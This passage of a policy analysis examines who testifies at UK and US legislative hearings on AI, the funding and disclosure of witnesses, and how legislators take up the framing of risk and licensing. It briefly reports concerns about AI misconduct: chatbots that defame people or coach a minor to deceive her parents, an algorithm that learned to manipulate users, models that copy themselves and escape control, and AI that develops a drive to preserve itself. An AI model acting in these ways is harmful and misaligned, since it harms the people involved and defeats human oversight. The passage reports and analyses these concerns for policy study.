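The Commons science committee's written evidence was more academic than its oral evidence. Universities and their staff sent about a third of the roughly 110 submissions. Technology companies and trade bodies sent about 13%, but held 21% of the oral seats. Several organisations concerned about present harms submitted written evidence but did not speak, including the civil liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong. Big Brother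 Watch later spoke to the human rights committee, and the TUC to the business committee. Their written submissions may have got them noticed, but other explanations are just as likely.

An open call for evidence can attract industry groups as well as outsiders. For example, ACT | The App Association (2025) told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about AI's "incredible potential" to improve the lives of British consumers. The committee received over 70 pieces of written evidence, according to its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

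The House hearing of December 2023 had no open call, and its written record leaned further towards business than its panel did. The index lists five outside documents, one from the software company Workday and four statements from organisations including the US Chamber of Commerce and the main manufacturers' association. Two Republican members submitted all five. Democrats could also have entered documents but chose to send the witnesses written questions instead. One hearing can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that letters submitted by members repeat the divisions on the panel, while an open call can correct for them.

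### Who is missing

People harmed by AI are almost absent from these lists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report describes women and girls whose images were turned into sexual deepfakes, prisoners profiled by software, and workers flagged by software for discipline without good cause. No one on the witness list is identified as belonging to any of these groups. Instead, the committee heard from people who speak for them. For its October 2025 session, announced in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025), it invited Amnesty International, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse.

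Some witnesses speak from personal experience, which their job titles may not show. The Commons science committee questioned a working science teacher, Joel Kenyon, about AI in schools. The House science hearing included Donald Overton, who runs a veterans' organisation called A11yVets ("a11y" is shorthand for accessibility). In September 2025, parents whose children had died after using chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired. They could describe what a chatbot had written to a child, which an academic could only summarise. But they were less well placed to explain how often this happens or which safeguard would have worked, so a committee needs both kinds of witness.

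Unions had three of the 128 British seats. The actors' union Equity spoke to the science committee alongside the music industry, and the Trades Union Congress and the public service union UNISON spoke to the business committee. None of the 34 people at the American hearings in the table represented a union. This is consistent with Ban and colleagues' finding that unions get more seats once a chair has a bill to defend, since most of these hearings explored a subject rather than a bill. The absence matters more on subjects like automation, because a union may know how employers are using a system long before a university does.

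The American hearings in the table had no federal officials either, although they normally make up a quarter of witnesses in Congress. The only public official was David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, who testified about election deepfakes. At the December 2023 hearing, members discussed President Biden's executive order on AI and draft guidance for federal agencies without hearing from anyone who had written either. This fits Ban and colleagues' findings on divided government, since a Republican House was examining a Democratic president, but federal officials were also absent from the hearings in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held both the House and the White House. Officials may be scarce on AI panels because few federal agencies have had as much to say about how AI works as the Department of Defense or the Treasury has about its own subject.

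British committees usually finish by questioning a minister. All four inquiries did so and also heard from several regulators, so members could put witnesses' complaints to the people responsible. That was impossible at the House hearing on White House policy.

Researchers based outside Britain and the United States are even rarer. Of the 32 research seats in the British inquiries, 25 went to people at British institutions and six to people at American ones. The last went to Iulian Serban of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded. Bengio was also the only researcher from outside the United States at the six Senate hearings. A few companies from other countries appeared, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere at the Lords inquiry. But when the Lords wanted to compare AI policy in China, the EU and the United States, they questioned three people at American institutions.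 Those witnesses may know the subject very well, but they are unlikely to know how a company or regulator in Shenzhen or Brussels experiences a rule.

### What witnesses have to disclose

Under House rules, witnesses from outside government must disclose their federal grants and contracts. They must also report money from foreign governments, whether paid to them or to the organisation they represent, if it relates to the subject of the hearing and was received within the past three years. Since 2021 they have also had to state whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule.

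The large gap in the House disclosure form is private funding. A think tank must report a small federal grant for work on AI, but not that a technology company or a billionaire's foundation pays for its entire AI programme. Some witnesses take an oath, but it covers false statements, not failure to mention a donor. Members can ask about funding during a hearing, but each has only five minutes and other questions to ask.

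It is easy to tell who pays a company witness, such as a vice-president of Microsoft. Funding is much harder to see when a witness represents a group with a neutral name. The App Association, for example, presents itself as a voice for small developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half its budget.

Academic titles occasionally name the funder. Neil Lawrence, who gave evidence to both the Lords and the business committee, is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, a post that Google's AI laboratory endowed. Most professors with corporate grants have no such title, so their funding is harder to identify. Lawrence may be no more dependent on a company than a colleague whose research assistants Google pays for.

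British committees publish more about their own members than about their witnesses. An appendix to the Lords report lists each member's interests, some of which involve organisations that gave evidence. Lord Kamall was an unpaid member of the advisory board of the Startup Coalition, which sent in a submission. Baroness Wheatcroft chaired a committee that oversees appointments at the Financial Times, which also sent one in. Lord Young had done work for BT, which gave both oral and written evidence. Such overlaps are common in a House whose members are appointed for their experience, and nothing suggests that any of them changed the report.

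The committee was more careful about its specialist adviser's outside ties than about those of its witnesses. The adviser, Michael Wooldridge, was an Oxford computer scientist who helped members with technical questions. He was also a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which supplied two oral witnesses and a written submission. He agreed with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry, and to stay out of the institute's policy work on the inquiry's core topics until the inquiry ended. The witness list gives only each person's name, job and evidence number, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out who funds a witness's institute.

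### The charge of corporate capture

Undisclosed money is one way to bring about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favour the interests of those they are meant to govern. The Lords committee called the risk "real and growing". Leach is concerned with a subtler version, in which companies don't need to pay for influence because legislators come to describe AI as the companies do.

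In May 2026, researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon published a study of corporate capture in AI policy. They identified 27 patterns in news articles.

News coverage is a sensible source because reporters find out about private meetings, job moves and draft amendments that never appear in a hearing record, often years before archives open. A catalogue of patterns also gives later researchers something definite to search for, and a committee clerk could use it as a checklist when deciding whom to invite.

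But news articles can't show how common capture is. Journalists write about a minister who changes a law after dinner with an executive, and have no reason to write about one who has the same dinner and changes nothing. The most successful lobbying may also leave no trace for a reporter to find. These problems bias a count of articles in opposite directions, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the coverage suggests.

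A reported pattern doesn't establish influence either. If a company tells legislators that a rule would slow innovation and they drop the rule, they may have given in to the company, already agreed with it, or checked the claim and found it true. To call the result capture, a researcher needs some idea of what the legislators would have done otherwise, and newspapers can seldom provide that.

Companies usually reply that they have knowledge committees can't get anywhere else, and that legislators who exclude them will write rules that don't work. This is partly true of a technology that a few firms develop largely in private. It justifies inviting them, but hardly justifies giving them five seats out of nine. A better reply is that companies want different things. The Lords heard from Meta, Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, which release or host models that anyone can download, and from Google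 DeepMind, which keeps its most capable models under its own control. Each side wanted rules that suited its business and had reason to point out the weaknesses in the other's argument. That protects a committee on questions that divide companies, such as whether to restrict open models, but not on questions where they agree, such as keeping their own liability low.

### When an official joins a company

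Capture can also happen when officials go easy on a company that might employ them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised a current case in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September 2026. The committee published the letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and has advised the prime minister on AI. Anthropic appointed him to what Onwurah called "a global lobbying role", and he intended to remain at ARIA. Because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, Onwurah saw "a clear conflict of interest".

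In the letter, Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked, probably most importantly, whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, meaning that the person steps out of particular decisions. Recusal works well when the conflict concerns one grant, but if the chair's other employer has an interest in half the portfolio, the chair would have to miss too many decisions to do the job properly.

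Onwurah didn't accuse Clifford of misusing information, and two jobs can conflict even if the person holding them does nothing wrong. The letter gave the government until 18 September to reply and said the committee intended to publish the answer.

The transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that Clifford gave evidence to the same committee, under a different chair, on 8 November 2023. He appeared as the prime minister's representative for that month's AI Safety Summit, so the table above accurately counts him as a public official. A job that began nearly three years later is no reason to distrust what he told MPs then, but a committee that hears from him again should introduce him differently.

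### The charge against safety philanthropy

Critics of the AI safety movement make a similar accusation, that a few wealthy donors have paid for the advice legislators receive about catastrophic risk. Their main target has been Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority for about a decade.

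Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to spend a year or more in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in a senator's office can draft questions, summarise research and suggest witnesses. This work may give the fellow more influence than a witness who speaks for five minutes, but it would not appear on any witness disclosure form.

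The critics argue that staff who worry about a future loss of control may leave less time for discrimination, fraud and surveillance that are already happening. They also argue that if fear of catastrophe leads to costly licences for the most capable models, the leading companies will gain an advantage over smaller rivals that can't afford them. This second argument is more pointed because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

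Horizon replied that it doesn't promote particular policies and that fellows work for the offices that take them on. Open Philanthropy has defended the programme as a way to bring technical knowledge into government. Supporters can add that Congress abolished its own technology office in 1995 and has struggled to hire people with that knowledge since. They also dispute the commercial argument, saying strict safety rules would fall most heavily on the leading companies, which have often lobbied against such rules.

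Part of this defence is strong, since Congress does lack technical staff and a senator can ignore a fellow's advice. But the funding can matter even if nobody instructs the fellows. A donor can pick an organisation because its staff already share the donor's worries, and that organisation can then recruit people who find its work appealing. Even if everyone involved is sincere and independent, a congressional office could end up with more people worried about catastrophe than it would have hired with its own money.

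Technology companies fund fellows in much the same way. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed a group of AI specialists in Senate offices with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Like Horizon, the association defended the arrangement by saying that funders don't choose or direct the fellows. Anyone who accepts this defence from Horizon has to accept it from the association too, unless there is evidence that one of them is breaking its own rules. The companies have a more direct financial stake in the laws Congress writes. A foundation's interest more often comes from its beliefs, which can be just as firm but are harder to identify from its accounts.

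Some witnesses have ties to both AI companies and safety philanthropy. Leach's table lists Toner as an academic formerly in the tech industry. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to set up Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which that foundation launched with a $55 million grant in 2019. Toner then joined the board of OpenAI and in November 2023 voted to remove Altman as chief executive. People suspicious of companies or of safety philanthropy could object to these ties. The ties don't show that Toner's testimony was wrong, but senators would have been better able to judge it if they knew about both the board seat and the grant.

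The same problem arises with other witnesses at newer hearings. Four of the five people on Hawley's "Rogue AI" panel came from universities or research groups, and none came from a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). By the standard test of industry dominance, the panel was unusually independent. But METR and the AI Futures Project rely on donations, and no general Senate rule requires their witnesses to name the donors.

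## How witnesses describe AI's risks and what legislators take up

A witness who fully describes a problem identifies the harm, its cause, the people responsible and the remedy. Legislators can accept some of these and reject others, so they may come to share a witness's fear without adopting the remedy the witness proposed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, identified a danger, its cause, who was responsible and possible remedies at the second "Oversight of AI" hearing in July 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He feared that people would lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He attributed this danger to AI systems pursuing fixed goals that leave out something people care about, which he called the King Midas problem. He held developers responsible and rejected the excuse that bad behaviour is too hard to prevent. His remedies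 included a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and the forced recall of systems that break the rules.

Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, took up the harm and the remedies. He asked the witnesses about a duty to build in "safety brakes" and said that recalls needed "teeth". He also repeated Russell's joke that humanity had answered an early warning about intelligent machines with an out-of-office email. But he did not ask about the cause, badly chosen goals, which affects how well the remedies would work. Russell's example was the social media algorithm, which learned to manipulate users because its makers rewarded clicks. A kill switch is little help against damage that builds up slowly, because nobody knows when to use it.

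### Four framings and the laws they favour

Four framings recur in American testimony on AI.

| Framing | What could go wrong | Laws it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | AI helps people build weapons, or escapes human control | Testing before release, licences, shutdown and recall powers |
| Near-term harms | Existing systems mislead, defraud or discriminate against people | Disclosure, labelling, bias assessments, privacy law, a right to sue |
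| Competition with China | The United States loses its lead | Export controls, support for chip factories and research, lighter rules at home |
| Cost of regulation | Rules block useful products or shut out small firms | Rules for particular uses, reliance on existing regulators, limits on state laws |

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a specific catastrophic risk at the July hearing. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. They found that existing models could supply some steps missing from Google and textbooks, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two or three years models "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces". He wanted outsiders to test new models before release and the government to fund better tests.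 People who share this worry tend to want controls before a model is released, because a lawsuit would be little use after a catastrophic attack.

Near-term harms already have victims. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the record of the first hearing in May 2023, New York University professor Gary Marcus gives several examples. One chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Another coached someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. People hurt in these ways can sue if the law allows it, and researchers can measure how often a chatbot makes things up. But Marcus also wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, much as Amodei did, so the pairings in the table are only tendencies.

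Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asking senators to weigh national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Amodei also appealed to international competition, but in support of strict standards for American companies. He argued that America would have "breathing room" to impose them if it secured its supply of chips and kept the technology from adversaries. Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat, because Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems.

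Hawley then asked Amodei whether his proposal for "securing our supply chain" should include limiting or banning components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong places, although he agreed that the United States should build chip factories faster. Hawley praised Amodei's point about supply chains and called for "strategic decoupling" from China. His office's press release the next day, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed supply chains among the subjects he had raised. Anyone who searched for Amodei's phrase would count this as uptake, even though Hawley had attached a different policy to it.

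In May, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. She argued that this would let Congress reduce the risks "without hindering innovation". Under that approach, software that screens job applicants would be subject to rules about hiring, but the general-purpose model underneath might not be subject to any. Most of the duties would fall on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose.

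Russell denied that there was any real trade-off between safety and innovation, since "an AI system that harms human beings is simply not good AI". But there can be one, because testing takes time and a small firm may give up on a useful product rather than pay for the tests. Amodei was more careful, saying that many rules involve important trade-offs but that a duty to report dangerous failures does not.

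### Three beliefs that senators and companies shared

Leach wanted to know which ideas about AI the participants in these hearings shared. She worked through all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, and marked statements rather than keywords, in passages one to six lines long, usually about three. She then grouped the passages into themes and wrote memos on the understandings of AI that emerged. She concluded that industry witnesses frequently voiced three beliefs and that senators took them up.

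The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Witnesses spoke of advances in health, education and climate, and Russell estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach argues that benefits on this scale make any present harm seem acceptable, and that participants rarely asked who would receive the benefits.

Participants also treated AI as inevitable. Dally said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal said of proposals to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach thinks this belief makes a legislator's job easier, because if AI can't be slowed, nobody has to decide whether to slow it.

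The third belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies build technology that carries American values, and that the country must stay ahead of rivals who would build something worse. Altman said at the May hearing that "U.S. leadership is critical" to developing powerful AI with democratic values in mind. Later in the hearing, according to Leach, Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

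Leach points out that witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that a strict law would stunt it. A company could reply that a strict law would only move the work abroad. That position is coherent, but a witness who holds it should give evidence that companies would move.

Leach is the study's only author and reports no second coder, so another reader might have found different themes in the same passages. She calls the beliefs frequent but doesn't say how many passages express each one. She also has no comparison group, such as hearings on another new technology or AI hearings with fewer company witnesses, so she can't show that industry testimony made senators talk this way, since they may praise every new technology.

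She also began with a critical view of AI and looked for beliefs that echoed older ideas of progress or reflected industry's interests. Early in the paper she writes that AI models copy rather than learn. Bengio, however, had told the subcommittee in July 2023 that these systems "are not just copying" but integrating information from many sources.

### Checking the quotations

The official transcripts support some of Leach's examples better than others. She labels Dally's remark about the American lead as coming from the first hearing, but the only witnesses there were Altman, Marcus and Montgomery, and her own table puts Dally at the third. The dates also affect her argument. She quotes Dally on the genie and then says that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, as though he had followed the industry. But by her own labels Booker used it at the first hearing, before Dally did.

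Some quotations stop just before the speaker turns to danger. Leach quotes Dick Durbin, who then chaired the full Senate Judiciary Committee, on AI's "enormous" potential. In the committee's transcript, his next words are "And then, of course, the danger, and it's profound, as well." Russell followed his $14 quadrillion estimate with Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control. Leach also links Amy Klobuchar's phrase "American way of putting things in place" to a hands-off approach, but she was asking for guardrails so that the United States wouldn't have to defer to other countries' rules.

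Leach claims that senators "lose the initial elements of uncertainty and qualification" in what companies tell them. Her main example is cancer. In May, Altman said OpenAI was building tools that might "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". Leach quotes Blumenthal at the July hearing listing a cure for cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

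But Blumenthal called the "promises of curing cancer" encouraging and hopeful in his opening statement in May, before Altman testified, so he hadn't picked up the idea from Altman's spoken testimony. He could have heard it in private, since he mentioned that he had already met Altman and Montgomery. He opened the July hearing by speaking of AI's "potential for benefits in curing diseases", which keeps some of the doubt. Leach has found a loosely worded sentence, but Blumenthal didn't consistently talk as though AI could already cure cancer.

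Blumenthal was at least as imprecise about AI's dangers. In July he told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio had said in his opening remarks that human-level AI could arrive within a few years or decades, and he now repeated that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could take a couple of decades. Senators dropped caveats about AI's dangers as well as its benefits, so a simpler explanation than industry influence is that qualifications are hard to keep in a short speech.

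Blumenthal also replaced the fear of extinction with the fear of job losses. In May he read Altman a line from Altman's own writing that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which is much vaguer than the line Blumenthal had read out.

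### An earlier case: privacy as control

Leach took part of her approach from the legal scholar Ari Waldman, whose *Industry Unbound* (2021) examines how technology companies talk about privacy. Executives described privacy as people's control over what they disclose, to whom and when. They testified at more than fifteen hearings of the Senate Commerce Committee alone from 2015 to 2020, and Waldman found that they described privacy this way at every one.

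Describing the problem as a lack of choice helps companies that collect data, because the remedy is then a consent form or a settings page. Responsibility passes to the user who clicks "accept", and the company can collect as much as before. According to Waldman, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer privacy, often adopted the industry's own practices in its reports and guidance as possible ways to comply.

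The hearings show how often executives repeated the idea but provide much less evidence of whether they persuaded anyone. American regulators had relied on notice and consent since the 1990s, so the executives were probably defending an established approach. The evidence about the commission is more informative because it concerns what a regulator did.

Senators applied the same idea to AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to "let people control their virtual you", and Altman agreed that people should be able to keep their personal data out of training. Hawley asked in July whether Americans should own their data and be paid when companies train models on it. Bengio replied that a model's output often can't be traced to a particular piece of data. That is a serious problem for any law built on individual control, since people can't easily charge for a use that nobody can identify.

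### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* responds to the editorial and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or something close to it.

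Critics argue that public attention is limited and catastrophe is more gripping than, say, a biased hiring tool, so politicians will spend their time on catastrophe. Some add that this suits AI companies, because a rule about machines that don't exist yet costs a company less than a rule about the product it sells today. The worry about attention is older than ChatGPT. One expert quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make the emergence of very powerful AI easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

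Others think drawing attention to one kind of concern helps the other, a view summed up in the title of a forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Campaigners against catastrophic risk often mention both. For example, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, named discrimination and disinformation alongside existential risk. Amodei told the July hearing that combining them was practical, because once the government has a system for testing models, it can add tests for misinformation, biological weapons or anything else.

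Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the crowding-out argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, balanced for ideology and sex. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

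The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
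| Immediate harms would be serious (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 fits the crowding-out argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The paper's title slightly overstates these results, because the experiments found no reliable distraction but didn't prove there is none.

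Survey participants can also rate two dangers nine out of ten, whereas a committee has to divide limited time between them. Senators at these hearings had seven minutes each per round, so a question about bioweapons left less time for one about hiring. A committee can also hold only so many hearings and advance only so many bills. Talk of catastrophe could therefore crowd a senator's other worries off the agenda, even if the senator remains just as concerned about them. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas a senator may hear the same warning from staff, donors and witnesses for years.

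The July 2023 hearing better shows how senators spend their time, though it is only one hearing. The witnesses devoted much of their opening statements to catastrophe. Blumenthal first asked about the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. Hawley asked who owned shares in Anthropic, and later about Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT at low pay. Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and telephone scams, and Blackburn about privacy and songwriters. Blumenthal returned to superhuman AI in the second round of questions.

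That hearing covered present harms as well as catastrophic risks. All three witnesses had listed bias or discrimination among AI's existing risks, but it received hardly any discussion. Elections and music drew more attention away from it than catastrophe did, probably because senators know more about them and hear about them from voters.

Politicians also have a reason to shift the discussion from extinction to more immediate concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which AI's effects on jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In July 2023, Hawley listed his priorities for legislation as workers, kids, consumers and national security.

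Some legislators have nevertheless taken up catastrophic risk. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes both Senate testimony and legislators' own statements. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for reducing extreme AI risks. In the passage quoted in the paper, the senators warn that adversaries or terrorists could misuse AI, and that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The passage resembles Amodei's warning about misuse but doesn't mention Bengio's other fear, an AI system that escapes control while pursuing a goal of its own. Congress already deals with weapons in its national security work, which may be why legislators took up that part of the witnesses' framing more readily.

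Another group of four senators, led by Schumer, asked committees to define human-level AI better and to work out how likely and how dangerous it was. They cautiously took up the question without accepting a witness's answer. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how many legislators were worried.

### Do the panels reflect expert opinion?

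Blumenthal could not easily have said "all of you agree" about superhuman AI to a random sample of AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

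About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can take a danger seriously and still think others exaggerate it.

Asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least worried respondents also knew least about the theory behind the worry. Across the whole sample, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

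Field suggests that better explanations of these ideas would help. They might, but the survey can't show that learning the theory makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to study it. Only about 10% of those invited replied. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so the average for that group is especially uncertain.

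Even with those weaknesses, the survey suggests that the July 2023 panel was one-sided. Amodei, Bengio and Russell all thought catastrophic risk deserved urgent action, and nobody spoke for the large minority who think the danger is overstated. Marcus had been more sceptical in May, when he said that AI with general, human-like abilities might be 50 years away. Senators who hear only from people worried about catastrophe could easily mistake the panel's agreement for the field's, although three witnesses can't represent a whole profession and a committee may reasonably prefer witnesses who have studied a danger.

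A much larger study gives the worried witnesses more support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

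Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the five most severe risks, Saeri and colleagues report the highest average, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even assuming practical safeguards, the average stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

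The researchers acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind when they answered, and a loss of $100 billion is far less terrible than a million deaths. The reported range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the highest estimate describes uncertainty about the average, so individual experts could differ much more widely. The results do not overturn Field's, because the two surveys recruited different people and asked different questions.

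The Delphi results make the division between catastrophic risk and near-term harms look less clear. The five risks that stayed above 10% include unemployment, which Blumenthal called his biggest nightmare, and concentration of power, which Hawley raised in July 2023 when he described a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI. Both senators chose familiar subjects that many experts think could also become catastrophic.

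Of the items on that list, environmental harm fits the Senate series worst, because none of the six hearings was about it. In May, Marcus mentioned the climate impact of training models, but only as a reason for countries to agree on one set of rules.

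## Company executives and the licensing proposal in the US Senate

Licensing is among the easiest to trace of the AI proposals that witnesses have made to Congress. A chief executive asked for it under oath, senators repeated it the same day, and four months later two of them made it the first item in a plan for legislation. Congress had not enacted it as of December 2026, and the executive has since argued against it.

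A licensing law requires a company to get the government's permission before doing something, such as releasing a model. Most other laws let the company go ahead, then punish it or let its victims sue if it causes harm.

### What the witnesses asked for

In his opening statement on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the most capable models. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked all three witnesses what rules they would make. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that models must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model can copy itself and escape.

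Any licensing law has to say which models need a licence. Altman told Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used to build a model, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A regulator can check computing power before training starts, but better algorithms may produce a dangerous model below the threshold. Abilities indicate danger more directly, but a regulator learns about them only by testing a model that already exists.

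Gary Marcus compared AI to medicines. He wanted developers to make a "safety case" to outside scientists, showing that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, before they released it to 100 million people. The agency he proposed would also monitor products after release and be able to recall them. Marcus wanted an international agency too, and argued that companies might support one because they wouldn't want to train a different model for every country. Altman agreed that the world needed common standards and thought that America's power over the supply of AI chips would help the country set them.

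Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and her answers about a new agency could be counted for or against it. When South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham asked her whether the US needed one, she answered, "I don't think so." On licences she said "some of them, potentially, yes". She worried that setting up an agency would delay action on present risks, which existing regulators could already address. Delaware Democrat Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Later, Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency as well, and she said, "Oh, absolutely."

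### Did senators get the idea from Altman?

The law firm Pillsbury was only partly right when it wrote that the positions of four senators who backed an AI agency that day "echo testimony of Sam Altman". One of the four, Vermont Democrat Peter Welch, had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. Graham had his own model, the commission that licenses nuclear power plants, although he mentioned it after Altman's opening statement.

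Licensing also had supporters outside the companies. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, the Georgetown centre that Helen Toner helped set up, told the House Science Committee that the United States might need a new agency to license AI software.

Altman's testimony probably gave senators political cover for licensing more than a new idea. Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". A senator who proposes licences is harder to portray as an enemy of industry when the head of the best-known AI company has asked for them.

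Other senators doubted that an agency would work. Josh Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow because they can take a decade. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought lawsuits would be slower than Congress. Richard Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles around" ten new agencies unless Congress gave the agencies money and scientists.

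Marcus said that a heavy licensing process could keep small companies out. Altman had just told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with lighter rules for start-ups and open-source developers.

### From a licence to a test

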